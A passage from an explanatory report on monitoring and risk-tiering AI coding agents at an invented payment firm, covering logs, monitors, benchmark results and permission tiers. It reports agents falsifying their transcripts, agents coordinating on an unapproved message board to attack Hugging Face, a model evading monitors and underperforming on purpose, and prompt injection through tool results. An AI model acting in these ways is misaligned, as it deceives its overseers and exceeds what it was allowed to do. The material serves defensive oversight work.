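| Messages between agents | The message channel | C asking the planner for shoppers' details |
| Data touched | The database and file store | A small task that read 400 files |
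| Changed files | The sandbox, which compares files before and after | An edit that no tool call explains |
| Model version | The supplier's response | A change of model in the middle of a task |

These records usually lack the model's full reasoning. The firm also relies on the supplier to report the version name correctly, so it still needs its fingerprint tests.

Wang and colleagues' survey of agent records also covers an agent's memory, meaning what it stores and when the agent retrieves it. They point out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. Suppose C reads a comment in an outside library that says the yen has hundredths, and then edits the refund code. The log shows where the idea probably came from, but someone still has to discover that the comment is wrong.

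### Why actions are better evidence than explanations

An agent's account of its work is generated by the same model that did the work. If the agent has misunderstood a task or followed a hidden instruction, its account may well repeat the mistake or make the action sound reasonable.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that doesn't see the agent's explanations of its actions. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a model approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. This monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, because hidden instructions often arrive in them. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor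 did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The payment firm has to adapt this design because its requests come from shops and may contain hidden instructions. Its monitor should treat the planner's task as the limit of what C may do, and use the shop's complaint only as background.

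*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that judge an agent's actions with monitors that judge the text around them. The comparison used about 6,200 records of agents at work, largely written by a language model for the test. On prompt injection, monitors that judged actions scored 0.99 and those that judged text scored 0.52. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful record as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both the harmful and the harmless prompt injection records contained the same kind of hidden instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent had refused to follow it, so a monitor had to look at the agent's response to tell them apart.

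A model's written reasoning can still help when the supplier provides it, because it may reveal a plan before the agent acts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that the standard tests also showed a decline from earlier models.

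OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may really behave better, but if the monitors relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour.

Records of tool calls can also be false if the agent can alter them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how they did it. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read the transcripts of their work, so they looked for ways to change the transcripts. They had falsified some entries, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

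The payment firm therefore takes each record from the program that did the work and stores it where no agent can write. If C's tool calls show two edits but the sandbox shows three changed files, someone needs to investigate.

### Fixed rules on single actions

The cheapest monitor is a list of rules in ordinary software. The permission check already refuses calls that C isn't allowed to make, and the firm can also have it raise an alarm. If C tries to open the release settings during the yen task, the check will block the attempt, but it should also alert someone, because the task gives C no reason to open them.

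Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they miss actions that nobody thought to forbid and harm that is spread over several permitted actions. For example, on Monday C might add a setting that turns off the check for duplicate refunds during tests. On Thursday, in another task, it might make the live refund code read its settings from the same file. Each edit looks ordinary, but together they let a shop receive the same refund twice.

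### A model that reads whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered, and its individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

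To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, but the test was limited because the model didn't always misbehave again in the replay. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, though one was a command to stop every process the model could reach on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion.

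A monitor that reads one task at a time would still miss the duplicate refunds, because C made the two edits in separate tasks. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which an agent spread a hidden goal over several submitted changes. A monitor that was shown more history still didn't catch it, but one that tracked suspicious signs as they built up did.

A correct alarm can also come too late. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window as the span from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, the agent at message 25 commits to sending a phishing email and at message 68 sends out the stolen data, so an alarm at message 71 is too late to stop the attack. For prompt injection, the typical window was only two messages long. When a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, the typical window was ten messages,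 and every monitor they tried was poor at raising its first alarm within that window.

Checking more often costs more. If each tool call adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the monitor rereads everything after every call, it reads 20.1 million tokens over a task with 200 calls, which costs about $40 at $2 per million. Checking after every tenth call costs $4.20, and checking once at the end costs 40 cents. But a check at every tenth message would fall inside a two-message window only one time in five.

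### People who review alarms and random samples

People can judge cases that neither the rules nor the monitoring model covers, but they can't do it hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands. Each session included one clearly dangerous command partway through. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

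Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and people working on someone else's code may be less careful than its owner. Even so, the decline within a session supports Anthropic's choice to ask people for only a few approvals a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewers should check some actions that raised no alarm to learn what the monitors miss. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident employees reported separately. That comparison is encouraging, but it covers only the incidents employees noticed.

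Random sampling will rarely catch a single harmful action. A reviewer who reads 50 of a day's 10,000 actions has a 0.5% chance of seeing it. Sampling is better for finding repeated faults. If 1% of all actions share a fault, a reviewer who reads 350 actions over a week has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

An incident may leave far more records than people can read. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. A firm that expects to investigate incidents should label every record with its task, agent and model from the start, so that people can find the few they need.

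### How well models monitor

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. They collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response to a similar request, which makes 3,010 samples. The examples fall into three groups:

- breaches of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code;
- answers that a misleading cue had swayed, where the same model had answered correctly without the cue;
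- specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task.

The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor passes as harmless, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

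Yang and colleagues give exact figures for four monitors, first when the monitor returned only a verdict and then when it also had to quote evidence:

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
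| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced the misses of all four, but only Qwen3-14B did not pay for this with more false alarms.

Models from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini missed comparatively little, while its open-weight GPT-oss-120b was among the monitors with the fewest false alarms. Of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the one that reasons before it answers missed much less. A firm can't assume that a model will work well as a monitor because a related model did.

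A firm might also train its own monitor on past incidents. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. A monitor that a firm trains only on its own past incidents could fail to detect new kinds of incidents.

These are mostly cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The harmless samples were also harder to classify than everyday work, since many were responses to a prompt designed to provoke misbehaviour. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode's false-alarm rate was only 0.4%.

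Auto mode's miss rate varied widely between tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few real actions, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the monitor detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which the limits of the user's permission were deliberately unclear and auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. A summary of a single experiment with 253 actions is thin evidence, but it suggests that a monitor needs a clear statement of what the agent may do.

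### Ten thousand actions and one harmful one

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, and one of them is harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 100 false alarms a day (9,999 × 1%) and 0.9 real ones on average, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer needs more than eight hours a day to check them all.

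The monitor still misses about 36 harmful actions a year. A second, equally good monitor can help, but the result depends on how the company combines the two and whether they miss the same actions. In this table, "overlapping misses" means the second monitor misses half of the actions the first one missed. The two monitors' false alarms are independent of each other in every case.

| Arrangement | Misses, if independent | Misses, if overlapping | False alarms a day |
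|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Two monitors, alarm if either flags | 1% | 5% | 199 |
| Two monitors, alarm only if both flag | 19% | 15% | 1 |

If either monitor can raise the alarm, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it. If their misses were independent, both would miss 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful actions. With the overlap, both miss 10% × 50% = 5%. The difference is about 15 harmful actions a year, and the company can't detect it from either monitor's miss rate alone.

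Requiring both monitors to flag an action nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Anthropic's monitor works similarly. A fast check, tuned to block when in doubt, wrongly flags 8.5% of real actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check that uses reasoning then reviews only the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For 10,000 harmless actions, that means 40 false alarms instead of 850.

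### A monitor from another family

The firm should prefer a monitor from a different model family than the agent, for the same reasons it chose a different model to review C's code.

The results for the four monitors give some support to this. When they returned only a verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety and permission breaches and GPT-4o-mini missed 49%. The gap was much smaller on specification gaming, where GPT-4o-mini missed 18% and DeepSeek-V3 missed 10%. On answers swayed by a cue, the two missed 33% and 29%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* doesn't report how often two monitors missed the same sample, so the share of these answers that both missed could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. It would be about 10% if their misses were independent.

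Even a model and a person can miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall (calculated from the published counts). Some commands were probably harder for everyone to recognise. Gradient Institute advises treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. The payment firm could therefore send a person every task involving a currency it has never handled, even if no monitor flags the task.

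A monitor from a different model family isn't worth using if it is much weaker. Anthropic uses one Claude model to monitor others. In an outside evaluation it commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the monitor because only 0.09% of the attacks had succeeded without it. The payment firm should plant harmful actions in copies of past tasks, as it did with faults, and count the actions each candidate monitor misses on its own and those the candidates miss together.

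### Messages between agents

The Hugging Face attack also shows why it isn't enough to watch agents one at a time. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its test apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unapproved message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that led back to it.

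Someone who read only one agent's record would have seen odd requests and experiments without knowing their purpose. The traffic was easier to notice, because more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

The payment firm has only five agent roles, but they share tasks, code comments, test files and saved task state. An agent can leave a message in any of these. The firm therefore logs everything that one agent can write and another can read, and raises an alarm when two agents exchange much more than usual or use a place that isn't meant for messages.

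Anthropic's monitor checks work when one agent hands it to another and again when the results come back. The first check is needed because a delegated task looks like a user request to the agent that receives it, so a monitor that watches only that agent may treat an unauthorised task as authorised. The second is meant to catch agents that read a hidden instruction partway through the work. The payment firm needs both checks between the planner and the coder.

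### Repeating the same test tasks

The firm can give C the same test tasks every week and compare the results to catch changes that C's fingerprint doesn't show.

Some of these tasks should tempt C to misbehave. One could contain a failing test that is easier to delete than to pass, and another could include a fake password in a file that C doesn't need. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. The firm should likewise add a test after every incident.

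Suppose, for illustration, that C normally misbehaves in 2% of these tasks, and that the firm runs 40 of them a week and raises an alarm at four or more failures. If C hasn't changed, false alarms occur in less than 1% of weeks. If an update raises the rate of misbehavior to 10%, the firm has a 58% chance of noticing in the first week and an 82% chance within two weeks. Smaller increases take longer to detect unless the firm runs more tests.

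### Stopping an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check an action before it runs, or let it run and report afterwards. The choice should depend on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it. C's edits in the sandbox can wait for later review, but a refund, a release or a message that leaves the firm needs a check first.

Holding a call until it has been checked slows the agent down. If a check takes three seconds, holding all 200 calls in a long task adds ten minutes, while holding only the ten that matter adds half a minute. False alarms also interrupt good work, so Anthropic's auto mode tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and calls a person.

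The firm has to choose what share of actions to sample for later review. If reviewers read 5% of actions, a repeated fault happens 20 times on average by the time they see it. At 25%, it happens four times. If each occurrence costs $10, reviewing 5% leads to an average loss of $200, which may be acceptable. If each costs $1,000, the average loss is $20,000, and the firm should sample more of these actions or block them.

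The sampling rate should also depend on the model's trust level. A model with a short track record needs frequent checks, and the firm can reduce them as that record grows. The firm should raise the rate again when the model's version changes. It should keep the check before an irreversible action even when the trust level is high.

Some suppliers run their own monitors. OpenAI added one to all tool-using requests from Astra's outside customers. The monitor is a useful extra layer, but OpenAI decides what it looks for, and that probably doesn't include a refund that is a hundred times too large.

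### The monitoring plan for Model C

C makes about 800 tool calls a day, spread over 20 tasks. Because its sandbox has no network connection, C can cause harm outside it only through its messages, its requests to the supplier or a finished change. The firm puts its blocking checks on those three routes.

| Subject | Plan for the coder on C |
|---|---|
| Log | Requests, responses, tool calls, results, messages, changed files and reported model version, in storage that no agent can write to |
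| Fixed rules | Check every call before it runs; alarm on any attempt to reach a protected file, a password or the network |
| Sequence monitor | B reads the task, tool calls and changed files after every tenth call, and again before a change leaves the sandbox |
| Messages | A checks every message to or from C before delivery |
| Human review | Every alarm on the same day, and two random tasks a day in full |
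| Test tasks | 40 a week, mixed in with real work |
| Stopping | The software stops the task after three refused calls in a row or 20 in total, and calls a person |
| Version change | All of C's tasks go to a person until C has passed its tests again |

B is the sequence monitor because it shares few of C's errors and has the highest trust level. Its instructions as monitor are separate from the reviewer's, and it doesn't receive C's explanations. But B also plans the tasks and reviews C's code, so one weakness in B could affect all three jobs. So the firm has A monitor the messages, because both agents that C communicates with run on B. If B ever becomes the coder, A or a person has to monitor it.

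B makes about 80 checks a day, plus one for each finished change. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, the firm gets about one false alarm a day. At the false-alarm rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the firm would get more than 30 a day, and its engineers would soon stop reading the alarms. The firm therefore has to measure B's false-alarm rate on its own past tasks before switching the monitor on.

The two randomly chosen tasks are a tenth of C's daily work. If a fault that B can't recognise appears in one task a day, a person will read an example after about ten working days on average. The firm could cut the sample to one task a day after three quiet months, but this would double the average wait to about 20 working days.

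## Setting risk tiers

The payment firm has graded its models by the evidence it has about them. It also has to grade their tasks, because the same mistake can do almost no harm in one task and a great deal in another.

### Why one grade isn't enough

Suppose Model C summarises public notices about bank holidays and gets 5% of the summaries wrong. Each wrong one wastes $2 of somebody's time, so the average loss is 10 cents a summary. Model B sends batches of refunds and gets only one batch in 10,000 wrong, but a wrong batch costs $40,000. The average loss is $4 a batch, 40 times as much, even though B makes mistakes far less often. C could therefore work with hardly any limits, but each of B's batches should be checked before it goes out.

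Merging the two grades into one score would hide the fact that the two jobs need different controls. On a scale of 1 to 3, C scores 3 for how little the firm knows about it and 1 for the harm from a bad summary, while B scores 1 for how little the firm knows about it and 3 for the harm from a wrong refund. Multiplying the grades gives both a score of 3. Testing C further would give the firm a better idea of how far to rely on its summaries. B's refunds need an approval or a limit on the amount, because more testing wouldn't make a wrong refund easier to recover.

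IMDA's framework also separates how harmful a failure would be from how likely it is. The factors it lists as making a failure more harmful include access to sensitive data, the ability to change records, and actions that are hard to reverse. It separately lists factors that make a failure more likely, such as greater autonomy, more complex tasks, and an outside party that provides or operates the agent.

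### Three consequence levels

The payment firm sorts actions into three consequence levels:

- **Reading.** The agent searches, summarises or gives a verdict, and changes nothing.
- **Reversible changes.** The firm can put everything back as it was before the change has affected anyone outside. Edits in the coder's sandbox belong here.
- **External or irreversible actions.** Something leaves the firm, or nobody can undo it. Payments, messages to shops, permanent deletions and software releases belong here.

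A firm can reverse a faulty release in minutes by restoring the old version, but it can't easily recover the refunds that the faulty version paid out in the meantime. The firm should therefore consider what could happen before anyone notices the mistake, as well as whether the release can be reversed.

A case study in the IMDA framework describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted internal IT requests into three risk tiers. It scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. In the middle tier (30%), the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the top tier (10%), which includes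 releases and security changes.

Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible and puts them in the lowest tier. That seems too lenient, because if an agent resets a password for an intruder, the company can reset it again but can't take back what the intruder has already read.

Reading can be irreversible too. When an agent on a rented model reads a complaint, the supplier receives a copy. The firm therefore decides once, for each supplier, which kinds of data that supplier may receive. Reading counts as an external action only when it sends the supplier data that the firm hasn't approved.

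People have to set these levels in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

### A table of nine cells

Three trust levels and three consequence levels make nine combinations. Each cell below gives the risk tier for one combination, meaning the permissions and monitoring that apply to it. Each entry lists, in order, the highest autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale of 1 to 5, the approval, the monitoring, and the permitted fallback. The table is an illustration for this invented firm, not a published standard. The percentages are guesses that a real firm should replace with its own.

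| Trust in the model | Reading | Reversible changes | External or irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Level 4. No approval. A person reads 10% of tasks. Fallback: any tested model | Level 4, in a sandbox. Two checkers on other models approve the result. A monitor reads every tenth call, and a person reads 10% of tasks. Fallback: a more trusted model or a person | Level 1: the agent only suggests. No approval can let it act. Every attempt raises an alarm. Fallback: a person |
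| Medium | Level 5. No approval. A person reads 5% of tasks. Fallback: any tested model | Level 4. One checker on another model approves the result. A monitor reads each finished task, and a person reads 5%. Fallback: a medium or high model, or a person | Level 4. A person approves every action. Software checks each call first, and a person reads the log the same day. Fallback: a person |
| High | Level 5. No approval. A person reads 1% of tasks. Fallback: any tested model | Level 5. No approval if software can undo the change. A monitor reads each finished task, and a person reads 2%. Fallback: a medium or high model, or a person | Level 4. A fixed rule approves small actions, and a person approves the rest. Software checks each call first, and a person reads 10% of the log. Fallback: a person |

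A fallback model follows the row for its own trust level and may receive only data that the firm has approved for its supplier.

Trust makes little difference in the reading column, where a mistake rarely does much harm before someone corrects it. It matters most for external actions, where a low-trust model can't act at all and a high-trust one can act alone within a limit. Even a high-trust model never gets level 5 for external actions, because its grade means only that nobody has found a serious fault yet.

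The software looks up the tier for each tool call using the model's trust level and the call's consequence level, so the same agent may read a file under one tier and edit it under another.

### What official schemes grade

Four official schemes cover parts of the same problem, and they differ in age and legal force. Singapore launched the IMDA framework on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, and a further update on 5 June. Six cyber agencies published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on 1 May 2026.

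The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) dates from December 2022 and has applied since January 2025. It aims to ensure that banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies can withstand and recover from disruptions to their technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

The US standards agency NIST is still writing its rules for agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of security controls that the agency makes by adapting its general baselines to a particular use. In August 2026, NIST listed overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

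| Scheme | What it grades | Does it bind? | Does it treat outside suppliers differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Uses of agents, by likelihood and impact | No | Yes, less visibility and control counts as a higher risk |
| Cyber agencies' guidance | Actions, by impact, likelihood and reversibility | No | Yes, it asks for approved lists and checks on where components come from |
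| DORA | Suppliers, and the business functions that depend on them | Yes, for EU financial firms | Yes, but it covers technology suppliers in general |
| US control overlays | Computer systems, by the harm a failure could do | Not on private firms | Not through a separate trust grade |

**Singapore's framework** comes closest to the nine cells, but it lists factors and leaves each organisation to combine them. It is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA advises buyers to ask outside providers for logs and narrow access keys and, if a provider doesn't offer them, to consider another product or keep sensitive data away from this one. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of the framework's case studies, confines agents in vendors' products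 to those products by default. MSD's rule resembles the table's low-trust row, except that it applies to every vendor, whatever evidence the vendor has provided.

The cyber agencies' guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. The payment firm likewise requires two agents to approve C's code before a person approves its release. The guidance doesn't recommend that the approving agents run on different models, so three copies of one model could satisfy it.

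The same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The payment firm goes beyond that advice by letting agents edit refund code and carry out releases. A cautious firm could follow the agencies and leave the whole external column to people. Newer Australian advice allows agents to gain autonomy gradually. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance do. In August, the Directorate's advice to individuals kept the limit to low-risk tasks and recommended human approval, particularly where agents may interact with outside services.

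**DORA** covers how much a firm depends on one supplier, which the nine cells leave out. Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) gives two questions that a financial firm must consider before it signs a contract for an important function: whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would have several such contracts with it.

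The payment firm would have poor answers to these questions about B, which plans the work, reviews C's code and monitors C. The firm gave B all three jobs because it trusts B most. Firms give more work to suppliers they trust, so the most trusted supplier can easily become the one whose loss would do the most damage. The firm should record each supplier's share of the important roles next to its trust level.

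DORA binds the firm directly if it holds an EU licence as a payment institution, because the regulation's text on EUR-Lex lists those institutions among the companies it supervises. If the firm only writes software for licensed companies, their contracts may pass some of the duties on to it. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the principle that a financial firm stays fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses outside technology, so the firm can't blame B's supplier for a faulty refund.

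As a last resort, authorities can also make financial firms suspend their use of a supplier that the EU has designated as critical, or end their contracts with it. The authorities have to warn the firm and give it time to carry out its exit plan, which Anthropic's customers didn't get when Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026.

NIST's general baselines set stricter controls for systems whose failure would do more harm, but they don't account for how well the owner knows the model. The agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) does include a recommendation that organisations plan for failures in third-party AI systems that they consider high-risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding regulation, but that its frameworks often influence supervisors and procurement standards. The payment firm may therefore first encounter the finished overlays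 as a condition in a customer's contract.

### The five roles in the table

The payment firm can now put its whole system together. The table shows the most serious action each role can take.

| Role | Model and trust level | Most serious action | What takes over if the model is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | B, high | Assigns tasks (reversible) | A, with a person checking the tasks |
| Coder | C, low | Edits code in a sandbox (reversible) | B, with a person approving changes to refund code, then a programmer |
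| Reviewer | B, high | Gives a verdict on code (reading) | A person |
| Tester | A, medium | Writes and runs tests (reversible) | B, with a person reviewing the code |
| Release agent | A, medium | Puts software into service (external) | A person |

B also monitors C's sequences of actions, and A checks every message to or from C.

The reviewer, B, belongs in the reading column only because a person still has to approve the release, so B's verdict has no effect by itself. If the firm removed that person, B's approval would become one of the last checks before money is transferred, and the firm would have to treat it as an external action.

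With these settings, the yen refund fix goes through the system as follows:

1. **Plan.** B reads the complaint, which includes a shopper's name. The firm has approved complaints for B's supplier, so this counts as reading. B writes the task "use each currency's official number of decimal places", which also covers the Kuwaiti dinar. It can assign the task without approval, because anyone can cancel it. A filter removes the shopper's name before the task reaches C.
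2. **Code.** C changes the refund calculation in its sandbox. It works alone, and the monitor reads the record after every tenth tool call.
3. **Review.** B reads the original complaint and the changed lines. It objects that a refund of 1.255 dinars would lose its last digit. A turns that amount into a test, the test fails, and C corrects the code. B then approves the change.
4. **Test.** A writes further tests from the shop's complaint. B checks the tests, and refunds in yen, dinars and dollars all come out right.
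5. **Release.** A prepares the new version. The release tool checks both approvals and fetches the results from the machine that ran the tests. An engineer looks at the changed lines, the results and the number of shops affected, and approves the release. A puts the version into service for one shop, then for the others a day later if no refund has broken a fixed rule.

The least trusted model wrote the entire fix but had no contact with live refunds. The engineer made one decision, about a change two other models had already examined.

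### When Model C changes

Two weeks later, C fails 6 of its 40 weekly test tasks. It usually fails about one, and four failures trigger the alarm. The version name in the supplier's responses hasn't changed, but C's contract lets the supplier change the model without notice.

C already has the lowest trust level, so lowering its grade would achieve nothing. The firm instead suspends C, as it would after an announced version change. Suspension is stricter than the lowest row of the table. A programmer takes the urgent tasks, and the rest wait. If the suspension lasts more than a few days, B can take over as coder, but then it can no longer review the code.

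The firm also has to review the work C has done since it passed its tests a week ago, because the change could have happened at any point in that week. C does 20 tasks a day, so it has finished about 100 over the five working days. Rereading them all at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours, so an engineer starts with those that affect the amount of a payment or refund.

An update to C also weakens the evidence about B. The trial that showed B shares few errors with C used the old version of C. The new version might share more of B's errors, so the firm has to repeat the trial before it relies on B's reviews again. Once C passes its own tests, it returns to the low level and starts a new record.

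### When Model B is unavailable

Now suppose C is working normally but B's supplier has a long outage. The firm loses its planner, its reviewer and the monitor that reads C's actions, all at once.

C is the only strong reviewer left for its own code, since A was right about only 8 of the 18 past changes that C misjudged. An engineer in a hurry might start a second copy of C, with fresh instructions, to review the code. To prevent this, the release tool refuses any change if the models that wrote and approved it come from the same family.

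A can plan new tasks and read C's records, though more slowly and less well than B did. A is then planner, tester, monitor and release agent, so a person has to do the reviewing. If a review takes half an hour, C's 20 changes a day would need ten hours. The firm therefore reviews only the four most urgent changes, which takes two hours, and leaves the rest in the sandbox.

The queue then grows by 16 changes a day and reaches 160 after two working weeks. Many of the changes will conflict by then, because each started from an older copy of the code. The firm should stop giving C new work when the queue reaches a fixed size, perhaps 30 changes. The outage slows the firm down, but the rules for C stay the same.

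### Raising and lowering a tier

A tier changes when either of its two grades changes. The firm uses these rules:

- **The rules for trust levels apply to tiers too.** Software can lower a tier at once, but only an independent person can raise one, by one trust level and for one role at a time.
- **The agent practises first.** Before it gets a new permission, it proposes actions for several weeks while a person decides. The firm counts how often they disagree and who was right.
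- **A good record never lowers a consequence level.** The level can fall only if the action itself changes, as it does when the firm holds refunds long enough for someone to cancel them.
- **Doubt about a consequence level means the higher one.** The firm can correct the grade after it has looked at the action properly.

The cyber agencies similarly recommend increasing autonomy in steps and withdrawing it after failures. IMDA lists reasons for a review besides a new model version, including changes to tools, business conditions or legal requirements. It suggests a light review for a small change to the instructions and a full one for a new model or more autonomy.

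To raise a trust level, the firm needs to know how much a clean trial proves. Suppose C completes 300 tasks without a failure. If C really fails on a share p of such tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing all 300 is:

(1 − p)^300

If the true failure rate p is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures is about 5%, as in the hidden-instruction tests. If p is 0.5%, it is about 22%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero or even below 0.5%.

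If no task fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so 3,000 tasks without a failure would lower it to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 tasks raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the consequence level. At 20 coding tasks a day, it means about one faulty change a week, which the reviewer and tester have a fair chance of catching. At 2,000 refunds a day, it means 20 wrong refunds a day. The same trial could therefore justify giving the model more freedom in the sandbox but none when it handles money.

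The firm can't simply wait for more evidence either. At 20 tasks a day, 3,000 tasks take 150 working days, or about seven months. A medium trust level expires after six months, so to show a lower failure rate in time, the firm would have to replay past tasks in bulk.

The calculation also fails if the tasks aren't independent or don't represent real work. If C repeats 30 tasks ten times each and always does the same thing on the same task, the firm has only 30 results and a limit of about 10%. If every task uses dollars, C could pass all 300 and still get every yen refund wrong. Attackers also don't choose tasks at random, and one who finds an instruction that works on C will use it every time.

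### Three objections

Actions in the same tier can differ greatly in potential harm. A $5 refund and a software update for every shop are both external actions, but the update could do thousands of times more harm. The firm can set limits within a cell to account for this. For a model with a high trust level, a fixed rule might approve refunds up to $50, while a person approves anything larger.

The firm could use more levels, but five of each would make 25 cells, and a trial of 300 tasks per cell would take 7,500 tasks, or about a year and a half of C's work. Finer levels would still need boundaries, and nearly identical cases would fall on different sides of them, as when a $49 refund goes through but a $51 refund waits. A limit on the amount also doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a small refund that reveals a purchase to the wrong person.

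**Small actions add up.** Under the $50 rule, an agent could send 2,000 refunds in a day, paying out $100,000 without a person approving any of them. The same applies to reading, since one complaint reveals little but 10,000 amount to a customer list. The remedy is a daily limit shared by all agents, say $5,000 in refunds and 200 complaints read, after which a person must approve every further action.

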